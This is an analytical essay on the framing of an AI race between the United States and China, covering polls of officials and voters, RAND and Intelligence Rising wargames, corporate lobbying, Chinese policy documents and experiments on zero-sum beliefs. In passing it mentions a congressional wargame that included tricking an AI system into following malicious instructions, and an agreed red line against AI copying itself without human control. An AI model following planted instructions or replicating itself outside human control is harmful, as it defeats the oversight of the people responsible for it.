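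Lin and Ralston suggest that the fairness message backfired because many Americans don't see China as an equal, so a demand for equal treatment sounds like a challenge to American primacy. If so, Chinese officials would hurt their own case by arguing that China has as much right to advanced chips as the United States. But Wang also accused his critics of hypocrisy, which could have annoyed even readers who had no objection to equal treatment.

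### Are policymakers harder to reassure?

The survey had too few policymakers to show that they are harder to reassure than other people. About 64 of the 255 policymakers read each of the four versions of the text. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error for a difference between two groups of that size is about half a point. If a message lowered policymakers' ratings by half a point, the survey would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, Lin and Ralston would have needed about 560 policymakers.

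By the same reasoning, the fairness message's effect on policymakers could easily be due to chance. Its effect on the public is more convincing, because about 480 members of the public read each version and the margin of error was only about 0.2.

Some of the encouraging results may also be due to chance. Testing three messages on four samples gives 12 comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. Testing subgroups such as Republicans and security experts raises that chance further. The three subgroups that responded to mutual gains also overlap, since a Republican can be a security expert, so they aren't three separate confirmations. Lin and Ralston say they do not want to overstate what one survey can show about mutual gains.

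Research on other subjects gives some reason to expect policymakers to respond like everyone else. In 2022, Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from elites and ordinary citizens. He found that scholars tend to exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions, and that many gaps between the groups' attitudes come from basic differences in their makeup rather than from expertise.

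The survey is also dated, since Lin and Ralston conducted it about a month after ChatGPT's release, before AI became a major political issue. By early 2026, Congress still saw China mainly as a security problem, while the White House was more open to engagement, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. Zhang and Kim (2026), in *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, add that the administration increasingly led China policy in the first half of 2026, leaving Congress to react. The gap between the public and the White House may therefore have narrowed, while the gap between the public and Congress persisted.

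Views of ports and railways also may not carry over to AI. Officials may see Chinese AI as more dangerous because its military uses are more direct. But a message about shared interests might be more persuasive for AI than it is for infrastructure, because a runaway AI system could harm both countries.

### Why officials might see more danger

#### Party

Party makes a large difference among policymakers, but it doesn't fully explain why they are more worried than the public. Even if everyone in the public sample had been a Republican, the public's average would have been at most about 0.28 points higher, much less than the gap of at least 0.82 points between the public and policymakers.

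The estimate of how worried Democratic policymakers were depends on how many of the policymakers were Republicans. If half were, the Democrats' average would have been at least 0.3 points above the public's. If seven in ten were, it might have been only 0.1 points above, and the finding that policymakers are unusually worried would mostly describe Republican policymakers.

#### Selection and training

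Security experts may worry about China because of their training. Lin and Ralston argue that these experts tend to interpret events as a contest between great powers, often by comparing them to European wars, while East Asia experts rely more on knowledge of the region. For example, a security expert may see a new port as part of a grand strategy even if the Chinese government mainly wants work for its construction firms.

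But people who already worry about foreign threats are also more likely to choose a career in security. Comparing experts at one point in time can't separate the two explanations. Researchers would have to survey the same people before they entered government and again several years later.

#### Information

Officials may also be more worried because they know things the public doesn't. In July 2026, after American lawmakers took part in a war game about Taiwan, Representative Michael McCaul said his committee had received extensive briefings on AI and that China was "three to five months behind us" (Defense One, 2026). The game included attacks using AI, such as a misinformation campaign and an attempt to trick an AI system into following malicious instructions.

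Official estimates differ, however. In May, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported a Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek's leading model about eight months behind the best American ones. The two estimates may refer to different abilities. A legislator who hears only the shorter estimate has more reason to fear that the United States would lose its lead if it paused.

#### Confidence and incentives

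Overconfidence could make officials harder to reassure. Lin and Ralston cite Jeffrey Friedman's study of about 2,000 national security officials. When these officials gave statements a 90% chance of being true, the statements were true only 58% of the time.

Suppose that one official is 60% sure that China is hostile and another is 95% sure. Both learn of a Chinese concession that they consider twice as likely to come from a friendly government as from a hostile one. If they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the first official's confidence falls to 43%, while the second's falls only to 90%. The second may support the same policies as before. An official could also be equally overconfident that China is harmless.

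Legislators may also have political reasons to sound worried. According to The Asia Group, members of both parties see electoral benefits in hawkish proposals on China, even though the public was close to neutral in Lin and Ralston's survey. Perhaps hawkish voters care more about the subject than other voters, or perhaps legislators overestimate how hawkish voters are. The second explanation would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that people overestimate how zero-sum others' beliefs are.

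### What people in government think about AI

Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) notes that Democrats and Republicans both invoke an AI race with China, but to justify very different policies. Several related polls of people in government cover domestic regulation or the likely fate of legislation, but not racing.

The news outlet Punchbowl News regularly polls senior congressional aides for *The Canvass Capitol Hill*. In one edition, 63% of aides (71% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans) said the member they worked for thought it important to prioritize legislation to reduce the risks of AI. But only 13% expected Congress to pass AI regulation that year, while 43% expected it to pass legislation on competition with China. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill June Edition* (2024), 49% said their member supported new tariffs on Chinese products, including chips,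 and 13% said their member opposed them.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) included the question closest to export controls. Of 85 aides, 23% thought Congress was likely to pass limits on semiconductor exports in 2026 and 58% thought it unlikely. This doesn't show how many wanted the limits, because an aide can support a bill and expect it to fail. The forecast may also have been too pessimistic, since by December 2026 Congress was close to banning sales of Blackwell chips to China.

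The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) describes another poll of aides, in which 57% wanted a combination of federal and state rules for AI. The question was about who should regulate AI, not how strictly.

Support for government regulation of AI among local US officials rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%. The surveys covered 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, but Hatz and colleagues can't be sure that it caused the change.

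These local officials seemed less certain about AI's effects on relations between countries. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflicts, and about as many did when asked about the probability of a war between great powers. Local officials don't license exports or negotiate treaties, but their answers suggest that holding public office doesn't by itself give people firm views about an AI race. A background in national security may matter more.

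Technology executives and researchers, who advise or lobby governments, seemed less worried than officials about China catching up. Brookings' *Technology competition between nations* describes a survey of about 285 of them, conducted after ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 10% expected China to surpass American technical capabilities within ten years.

The sample was not random, and more than 60% of respondents worked in semiconductors or other advanced hardware, which gave many of them a commercial interest in continued trade. Respondents also seem to have underestimated Chinese chipmakers. More than 90% expected foreign companies to dominate China's market for the most advanced chips, yet Chinese companies have since taken a large share of the country's AI chip market.

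### Simulated AI races

Simulation games can show what officials and experts might do in a crisis, rather than what they tell pollsters. In Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and AI companies in a race to develop advanced AI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

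The American team's decision could reflect a zero-sum belief, fear of China's armed forces or a wish to win the game. Intelligence Rising may also have encouraged rivalry by putting players on competing teams. In Tolkin's experiment, writing about a sporting contest was enough to strengthen people's zero-sum beliefs.

RAND's games provide more evidence about the players' reasons. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario in which players advise the American president. The players first learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. They then hear that an American company says it has already reached AGI and wants government support.

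Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

These differences are consistent with the earlier models of racing, in which a state's best choice depends on the size of the prize and how bad a disaster would be. Two players with the same zero-sum beliefs could disagree about whether to race because one expected a worse accident. But a player who already favoured talks with China might have emphasized safety to support that position, so the games don't show whether concern about safety came before support for talks.

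The scenario was also run only six times. Girven, also of RAND, reports that the wider series had 52 two-hour sessions and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. At that rate, about 80 people would have played this scenario. But they can't be counted as 80 independent answers, because players discuss their decisions together and one persuasive person can sway a whole group.

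The stakes are also imaginary, since players don't have to live with a war if they recommend a risky policy or answer to voters if they recommend restraint. Researchers could test whether officials are more inclined to race than the public by giving the same scenario to groups of officials and groups of ordinary citizens and comparing their decisions.

### Chinese officials and experts

Experts who advise Congress disagree about what Chinese officials want from AI. At a House hearing on 16 April 2026, Chan (2026) testified that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. At the same hearing, Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, called China an adversary with "grand ambitions to overtake the United States by 2030". Both could be right, since China could aim to lead in using AI without trying to build AGI. But a legislator who heard only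 Mahmood would have more reason to support a race.

Chinese experts have been willing to work with Americans on safety. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in an annual essay contest, describes 12 rounds of talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since 2019, which produced a shared glossary of AI terms related to national security. At a separate meeting in Beijing in March 2024, researchers from both countries agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human control.

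The experts who attend such meetings are probably more interested in cooperation than their colleagues who don't. Chinese research institutions are also closer to the state than American ones, so American experts can't always tell whether a Chinese expert is speaking personally or for the government. That closeness gives Chinese researchers more influence at home. In Washington, by contrast, the essay argues that the experts who talk to China and those who brief Congress mostly belong to separate professional circles.

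The Brookings survey of the technology industry included about 100 people at organizations with headquarters in China. They broadly agreed with respondents at American companies about China's prospects. They were slightly more optimistic than the others about China's chances in seven of the 14 parts of the industry they were asked about, and slightly more pessimistic in the rest. National pride therefore doesn't seem to have affected their forecasts much, but forecasting which companies will succeed is different from deciding whether their success would harm the other country.

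## Where does the race framing come from, and whom does it serve?

The race framing presents AI development as a contest that one country will win. It became common in Washington after China published a national AI plan in 2017, and American companies have since used it to seek defence contracts and resist safety rules. The companies' interest in the framing doesn't make it false, but China's policies don't clearly show that it is pursuing the goal many Americans have in mind when they talk about the race.

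### From a Chinese plan to an American race

In 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that called the contest at least as consequential as the space race. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, likewise links such talk to a revival of comparisons with the American–Soviet rivalry.

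Some of the main statements about this competition are zero-sum, and others are only competitive.

| Speaker or document | Words | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|
| China's State Council, 2017 | Goal of becoming a world leader by 2030 (paraphrase) | No, only competitive |
| Mark Zuckerberg, to the Senate, 2018 | "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" | No, only competitive |
| US National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" | Not necessarily, but it describes a threat |
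| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | "a race to achieve global dominance" | Yes |
| Mahmood, at a House hearing, April 2026 | "grand ambitions to overtake the United States by 2030" | Only about rank |

The American plan of 2025 is more openly zero-sum than the Chinese plan of 2017. The American plan aims for dominance in AI, which only one country can have, while the Chinese plan aims to be among the world's leaders. A government that wants to be a leader may still privately hope to be the only one.

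The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, included many people from the industry. It recommended more research funding and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, both of which could strengthen the United States without weakening China. It also recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, which work by holding China back.

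The definition of winning the AI race changed between the Biden and Trump administrations. Under Biden, many officials thought the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. Under Trump, David Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The two goals call for opposite policies on chip sales, yet both administrations described their policy as a way to win a race.

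### What companies gain from it

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors argue in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026) that technology companies have used the race framing to influence American policy. One of the co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which sets out much of the paper's evidence.

Some of the race framing comes from executives whose companies win military contracts. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, has said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI", which is a zero-sum claim. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

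These figures show that the companies had a lot to gain, but not that their warnings won them the money. The Pentagon might have bought the same products from companies that never mentioned China. A better test would compare the contracts of similar companies that did and did not give such warnings.

The evidence about OpenAI is more direct. According to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In its comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times. It did so in every proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data.

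#### The argument against regulation

The law professor Gilad Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. For this to make sense, Abiri argues, three things have to be true:

- The country that deregulates gains a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow companies down a great deal.
- The extra speed makes the country safer overall, even after counting the new dangers.

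Abiri rejects all three. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. On the second, he cites companies that say well-designed rules have helped them develop products. On the third, he argues that deregulation would leave dangerous tools within reach of hostile governments and terrorists. Supporters of a race could answer the first point by saying that even a brief lead would be enough if it gave a decisive strategic advantage. But that reply depends on a disputed prediction about superintelligence, and most arguments against regulation don't include it.

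Abiri thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it never became law.

#### California's SB 1047

Companies used the race argument in the campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

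Whether a law like this could have that effect depends on how it slows companies down. Suppose the best American models are eight months ahead of China's, as the Commerce Department estimated in May 2026. If testing delays each release by a month but doesn't slow the research behind it, the lead falls to seven months and stays there. If the law instead slows American research by 10%, the lead shrinks by about 1.2 months a year and disappears after six or seven years, assuming China's pace doesn't change. A requirement to test models before release is closer to the first case, unless companies also have to wait before using the models in their own research.

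The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were. So although an investor used the race framing to argue against regulation, this case doesn't show that the framing decided the outcome.

Some people in Washington say the argument works. According to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, claimed that when he brings up China, policymakers who favour regulation switch to "we need to beat the Chinese". In the same article, the journalist Shakeel Hashim said that experienced lobbyists talk about China because it works. Neither source is independent, since Andreessen was describing his own persuasiveness and Hashim co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*.

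### An argument can serve an interest and still be right

Palantir would benefit from higher military spending whether or not China was a threat, so its interest in that spending doesn't rule out a real threat. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticizes the idea of a decisive race to AGI but accepts that "the competition with China is real and the risks are genuine". AI also has real military uses, and the Chinese government itself announced that it wants to lead in AI by 2030.

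Many American officials seem to believe in the race too. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff came back to China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes them as saying that the staff were "unusually blunt in private" about wanting to keep China from winning the AI race. Such conversations are better evidence of belief than speeches, although officials also talk to reporters to influence coverage.

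Schmidt and Wang have also publicly acknowledged the risks of racing, which makes them hard to dismiss as salesmen. Shortly after Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a newspaper advertisement saying "America Must Win the AI War", but he and Schmidt also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns of the risks officials might take to avoid falling behind.

The motives of people who want to slow down are also open to suspicion. According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), Sacks told AI executives to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", because they could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Anthropic would also benefit if chip controls held back its Chinese competitors. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and has paid for research that supported chip controls, although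 the article also criticizes that network.

Almost everyone in this debate has an interest in its outcome. That doesn't refute their arguments, but it is a reason to ask for better evidence. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies know more than the public about what their models can do, but not about what the Chinese government wants.

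### What Chinese policy aims at

Chinese policy documents focus much more on using AI throughout the economy than on building AGI. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, describes China's AI policy as consistent since 2017, though its focus is now broadening from developing AI to spreading its use. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan's most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with the country's demographic problems.

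China's Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI only as something to "explore development paths for". The Chinese term for AGI can also be translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like the goal of a race.

In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the "steam engine, electricity and the internet". One country can use such technologies without depriving another of them, although countries have competed over them. Beijing called Amodei's slowdown plan a Cold War script.

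This language also serves Chinese officials, who benefit if other countries see the export controls on China as relics of the Cold War. The officials have also acted like competitors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of a one-trillion-yuan investment and a report that the authorities told AI leaders, for security reasons, to avoid travelling to the United States.

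China's actions, which are harder to fake than speeches, so far don't suggest that it is racing to AGI. Transformer notes that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also think the approval of H200 chip sales to China suggests that the United States hasn't been racing consistently either.

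Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion raised by Zhipu AI with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI to show that Chinese companies invest far less in AGI. This comparison covers only one company on each side, and national totals would be a better guide. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A secret government project might also leave few public signs.

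China's goals may also depend on its resources. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on AI safety in Beijing, says that betting everything on ever more computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones. If so, the government might become more interested in AGI once it had enough chips. The evidence therefore supports a claim about China's present policy but doesn't show that China will never race.

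One passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely "a fiction" and describes the real race to AGI as mainly between American companies. If that is right, a company that says it must hurry because of China may be more worried about its American competitors.

#### How a false framing could become true

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) gave the first systematic account of the risks of talking about an AI race and, separately, the risks of having one. Talking about a race can make it harder to discuss safety openly across borders, and it can start a race where none existed. An actual race could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety.

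An incident in Shanghai in 2025 fits their warning. The United States published its AI Action Plan while the city was hosting an international AI conference. One Chinese participant told Samm Sacks, an American researcher, that the plan's line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, and Chinese companies may have had other reasons to resist guardrails. But it shows how American rhetoric could plausibly strengthen those in China who want to race.

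American rhetoric can have the same effect at home. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". A politician who expects that reaction has a reason to avoid such meetings, even if they would make both countries safer.

### Calls to slow down, and Trump's objection

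In late 2026, some prominent people described AI as a danger that companies and countries should manage together. Their proposals differ on who would take part and whether development would slow.

| Proposal | Who would take part | Would it slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Companies and governments | Yes |
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, 30 November | AI laboratories | Only when safeguards were not ready |
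| Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, 30 November | Governments | Not necessarily |

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before passing each limit. The proposal treats safety as a shared interest, but its effect on the rivalry between countries would depend on whether Chinese laboratories joined. If they didn't, an American company could keep to the agreement while a Chinese one passed the limit.

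Burnham wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and incidents. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors.

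None of the compact's four terms limits speed or capability, so a country could accept them all and still try to lead. That may make the compact easier to agree on, but also less useful to anyone who thinks the pace itself is the danger.

Eleven weeks earlier, Trump had responded to Amodei and others by objecting to a slowdown. In a post quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), he complained of a conspiracy against AI and data centres and said "the only one that is happy about it is China". Johnson opposed a moratorium on similar grounds. NPR quotes him as saying that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

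This objection makes most sense against a slowdown by the United States alone. It applies to the OpenAI proposal only if Chinese laboratories stay out. It needs a further reason, such as fear of cheating or a zero-sum belief, to apply to an agreement that binds both countries equally, and Trump didn't give one.

Vice President JD Vance objected for a different reason, telling reporters that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like a Trojan horse. Altman announced that OpenAI would delay going public until at least 2027, partly because of safety. This is some evidence of sincerity, because the delay may cost the company money. It resembles the costly signals that Lin and Ralston studied, though companies can delay selling shares for several reasons.

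Before Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in September, experts expected no agreement to slow AI development, and both leaders seemed uninterested in one, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). The two governments announced their AI safety channel later that month.

### From leaders to the public

Most people have little time to study Chinese AI policy, so they rely on others they trust. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that citizens tend to accept political messages from their own side and reject those from the other. If leaders of both parties agree, people who follow the news should move toward the leaders' shared view. If leaders disagree, those people should split along party lines, while people who pay little attention change less.

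American leaders of both parties talk about a race with China, but they disagree about regulation. After Amodei's essay, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for action to slow AI development, while Trump and Johnson dismissed the idea. Zaller's account implies that Americans will broadly agree about wanting a lead but increasingly disagree about slowing down.

The polls only partly support this. Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In the AP-NORC poll, taken about two weeks after Trump's remarks, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too fast. But more than half of Republicans said so too, despite Trump's message, so his influence has limits. Without a poll from early September that asked the same question, we cannot tell whether his remarks changed anyone's mind.

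Leaders' statements might also explain why fewer Republicans than Democrats think China is ahead in AI. Trump often says the United States is leading, and his supporters may believe him. They may also feel more confident about their country when their party is in power.

Companies also try to reach voters directly. The Meta-funded American Edge Project ran Facebook and television ads in 2025 about an AI race with China. A political fund launched by Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz has raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Brockman has also backed a proposal for shared limits.

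Spending on advertisements doesn't show that they persuade people. To measure the influence of leaders and companies, researchers would have to show people the same claim about China, attributed at random to Trump, Amodei or no one. If Republicans agreed with it more when it was attributed to Trump, the difference would be due to the speaker rather than the argument.

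## Can support for racing, or the belief behind it, be changed?

Short messages and survey questions have changed Americans' support for racing in AI, and a brief exercise has changed people's general zero-sum beliefs. But no published experiment appears to have changed zero-sum beliefs about AI and then checked whether support for racing changed.

Support for racing and the zero-sum belief behind it can change separately. A warning about accidents could turn someone against a race even if they still believe that China's gains are America's losses. An article about American patients who benefit from Chinese research could weaken that belief in someone who still wants to race because they expect China to cheat. Because threat is one cause of zero-sum beliefs, a frightening text about an arms race might even make people warier of racing but more inclined to see relations with China as zero-sum.

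### Warnings about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested three messages about military AI on 2,000 Americans, and published the results in January 2019 in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All the participants read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, weapons and propaganda. A control group read nothing else. The other three groups each read one further message:

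- **Nationalism:** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a security official compares China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risks:** The two countries may rush to use military systems that they can't control, which could cause a catastrophe. Elon Musk calls competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
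- **Common humanity:** The same warning about loss of control, followed by a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared the dangers of AI but thought that researchers could create it for the good of the world.

Everyone then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

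The averages below are calculated from the answers in *Appendix B* from the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research group that published the survey. The calculation replaces each "don't know" with the overall average, as Zhang and Dafoe's own analysis does.

| Message | Invest in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Nationalism | 0.54 | 0.46 |
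| War risks | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Only the war risks message had a statistically clear effect, and only on support for military investment.

#### What the 27% means

Zhang and Dafoe report that the war risks message reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. That is 27% of the control group's average of 0.61, or about 0.17 points on a scale from −2 to 2. As in Nguyen and colleagues' trade experiment, the percentage looks large only because the scale has zero at its midpoint. If the same answers were scored from 1 to 5, the fall would be less than 5%.

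In the control group, 49% of people agreed with military investment and 14% disagreed. After the war risks message, 46% agreed and 20% disagreed. GovAI's *Executive summary* says that information about the risks "slightly decreases" support, which makes the effect sound smaller than the 27% does.

Even this small effect may be due to chance. With six comparisons, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 26% even if no message had any effect. The common humanity message also gives reason for doubt, because it contained the same warning word for word but left support for military investment almost unchanged. The effect could still be real if Musk's mention of a world war made the difference, or if Hawking's hopeful words cancelled out the warning.

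The nationalism message made the standard argument for a race but didn't increase support for military investment, possibly because the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning. Every participant saw some version of the race framing, so the experiment can't show how that framing affects people who haven't already seen it.

#### Military investment and cooperation

Support for more military AI was almost uncorrelated with support for cooperation with China (−0.05), so a message that weakens support for one policy won't necessarily strengthen support for the other. The war risks message had no clear effect on support for cooperation.

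The correlation was somewhat stronger among people who had read the war risks message (−0.12) than in the control group (−0.06), according to GovAI's *Appendix C*. Zhang and Dafoe infer that the message made people more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. But each group had only about 500 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that future messages state explicitly that investment in military AI makes cooperation less likely.

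Such messages may have limited effect, because readers who accept that cooperation would be good may still expect it to fail. Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely the two countries were to be able to cooperate on particular problems. The average answer was 48% for ensuring that AI systems follow human values and 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy.

### Questions about China

In a 2024 poll, support for the fastest possible AI development rose from 19% to 33% after voters answered two questions about China. The poll, *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat*, covered 2,000 registered voters between 11 and 14 May. Its sponsor, America's New Majority Project, is a partisan group linked to Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, whose company Gingrich360 helped conduct it.

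Voters first chose between policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible and policies that limit its development. They then read that slowing down could lead to China and its Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI, and said whether this or rapid American development was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Chinese leadership in AI was chosen by 43% and rapid American development by 36%. Next, they said how much they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, and 74% had no trust that it would. Finally, they answered the first question again.

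| Group | Wanted the fastest development at first | Wanted it after the questions about China |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 19% | 33% |
| Republicans | 19% | 35% |
| Democrats | 24% | 36% |
| Baby boomers and older | 14% | 30% |
| Generation X | 16% | 36% |
| Generation Z | 34% | 35% |

Support for limits fell from 66% to 50% but stayed well above support for speed. The youngest voters hardly changed their answers, perhaps because only 23% of them thought a Chinese lead was the greater risk.

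The poll had no control group of voters who answered the same question twice with unrelated questions in between. Some people change their answers when they hear a question again, and the repeated question began with the word "Now", which may have suggested that a new answer was expected. The 14-point rise may therefore overstate the effect of thinking about China.

The questions also combined several reasons for racing: the risk that a slowdown would end the United States' lead, a reminder of the Communist Party, and the possibility that the party would break an agreement. Voters who switched to favoring speed may have been responding to any of these. None of the questions described China's gains as America's losses, so the poll doesn't show that a zero-sum belief caused the change.

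### Newer evidence about AI

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that arguments about winning the AI race have limited appeal, although most of the surveys didn't test whether people changed their minds. According to Swartz, a March 2025 Change Research poll found that a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. Both that poll and the firm's 2026 poll presented the competitiveness argument, and most voters chose caution. But neither poll randomly assigned some voters to a version without the argument, so the results can't show how many people it persuaded.

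Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked voters whether they agreed with statements by well-known people, without naming the speakers. Among voters, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed with David Sacks's statement that the country must "do everything we can to help our companies win", partly by removing red tape. Pope Leo XIV's statement was that the builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 60% agreed with it.

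The pope's statement is easier to accept because it doesn't mention a downside, whereas a person might reject Sacks's only because they like regulation. The survey also measured whether people agreed with the statements, not whether the statements changed their minds. But about 44% neither agreed nor disagreed with Sacks, so many voters may be open to arguments on either side. The survey's publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws.

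In a small experiment described in the forum post *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, participants imagined a crisis that a race might lead to. They read that their national security team unanimously recommended a military strike in response to a possible existential threat, and 38% authorized it. These participants put the chance of a US–China agreement not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons at 48%, compared with 39% in a control group. The combined result across four such forecasts was only just significant (*p* = 0.04). The scenario may have led people to expect agreements by making the danger seem more real, but the forecasts covered the next 100 years and don't show whether people wanted an agreement now.

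None of these studies tested the most relevant offer, a slowdown by both countries with reliable inspections. Since 74% of the voters in the 2024 poll didn't trust China to comply with an agreement, explaining how inspectors would catch cheating might change more minds than another warning about war.

### Changing zero-sum beliefs

The strongest experiment on zero-sum belief is Balietti and Marino-Fages's study of 2,116 British adults. In August 2024, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two exercises. In the zero-sum exercise, people described a time in their education or career when one person could succeed only if another lost out. In the positive-sum exercise, they described a time when several people could succeed without harming each other.

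Both groups then imagined being a neighbourhood leader, the head of a technology firm and an official in a country with a trade advantage, and chose what they would do in each role. The actions each group could choose from reflected the outlook of its exercise. This kind of treatment, called a prime, brings an idea to mind before people make a decision but gives them no new information.

People who did the zero-sum exercise scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on an index of zero-sum beliefs. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the average person in that group would outscore about 60% of the other group. The exercises didn't change people's views on whether fate or their own actions determine their lives, so participants weren't just giving more pessimistic answers to everything.

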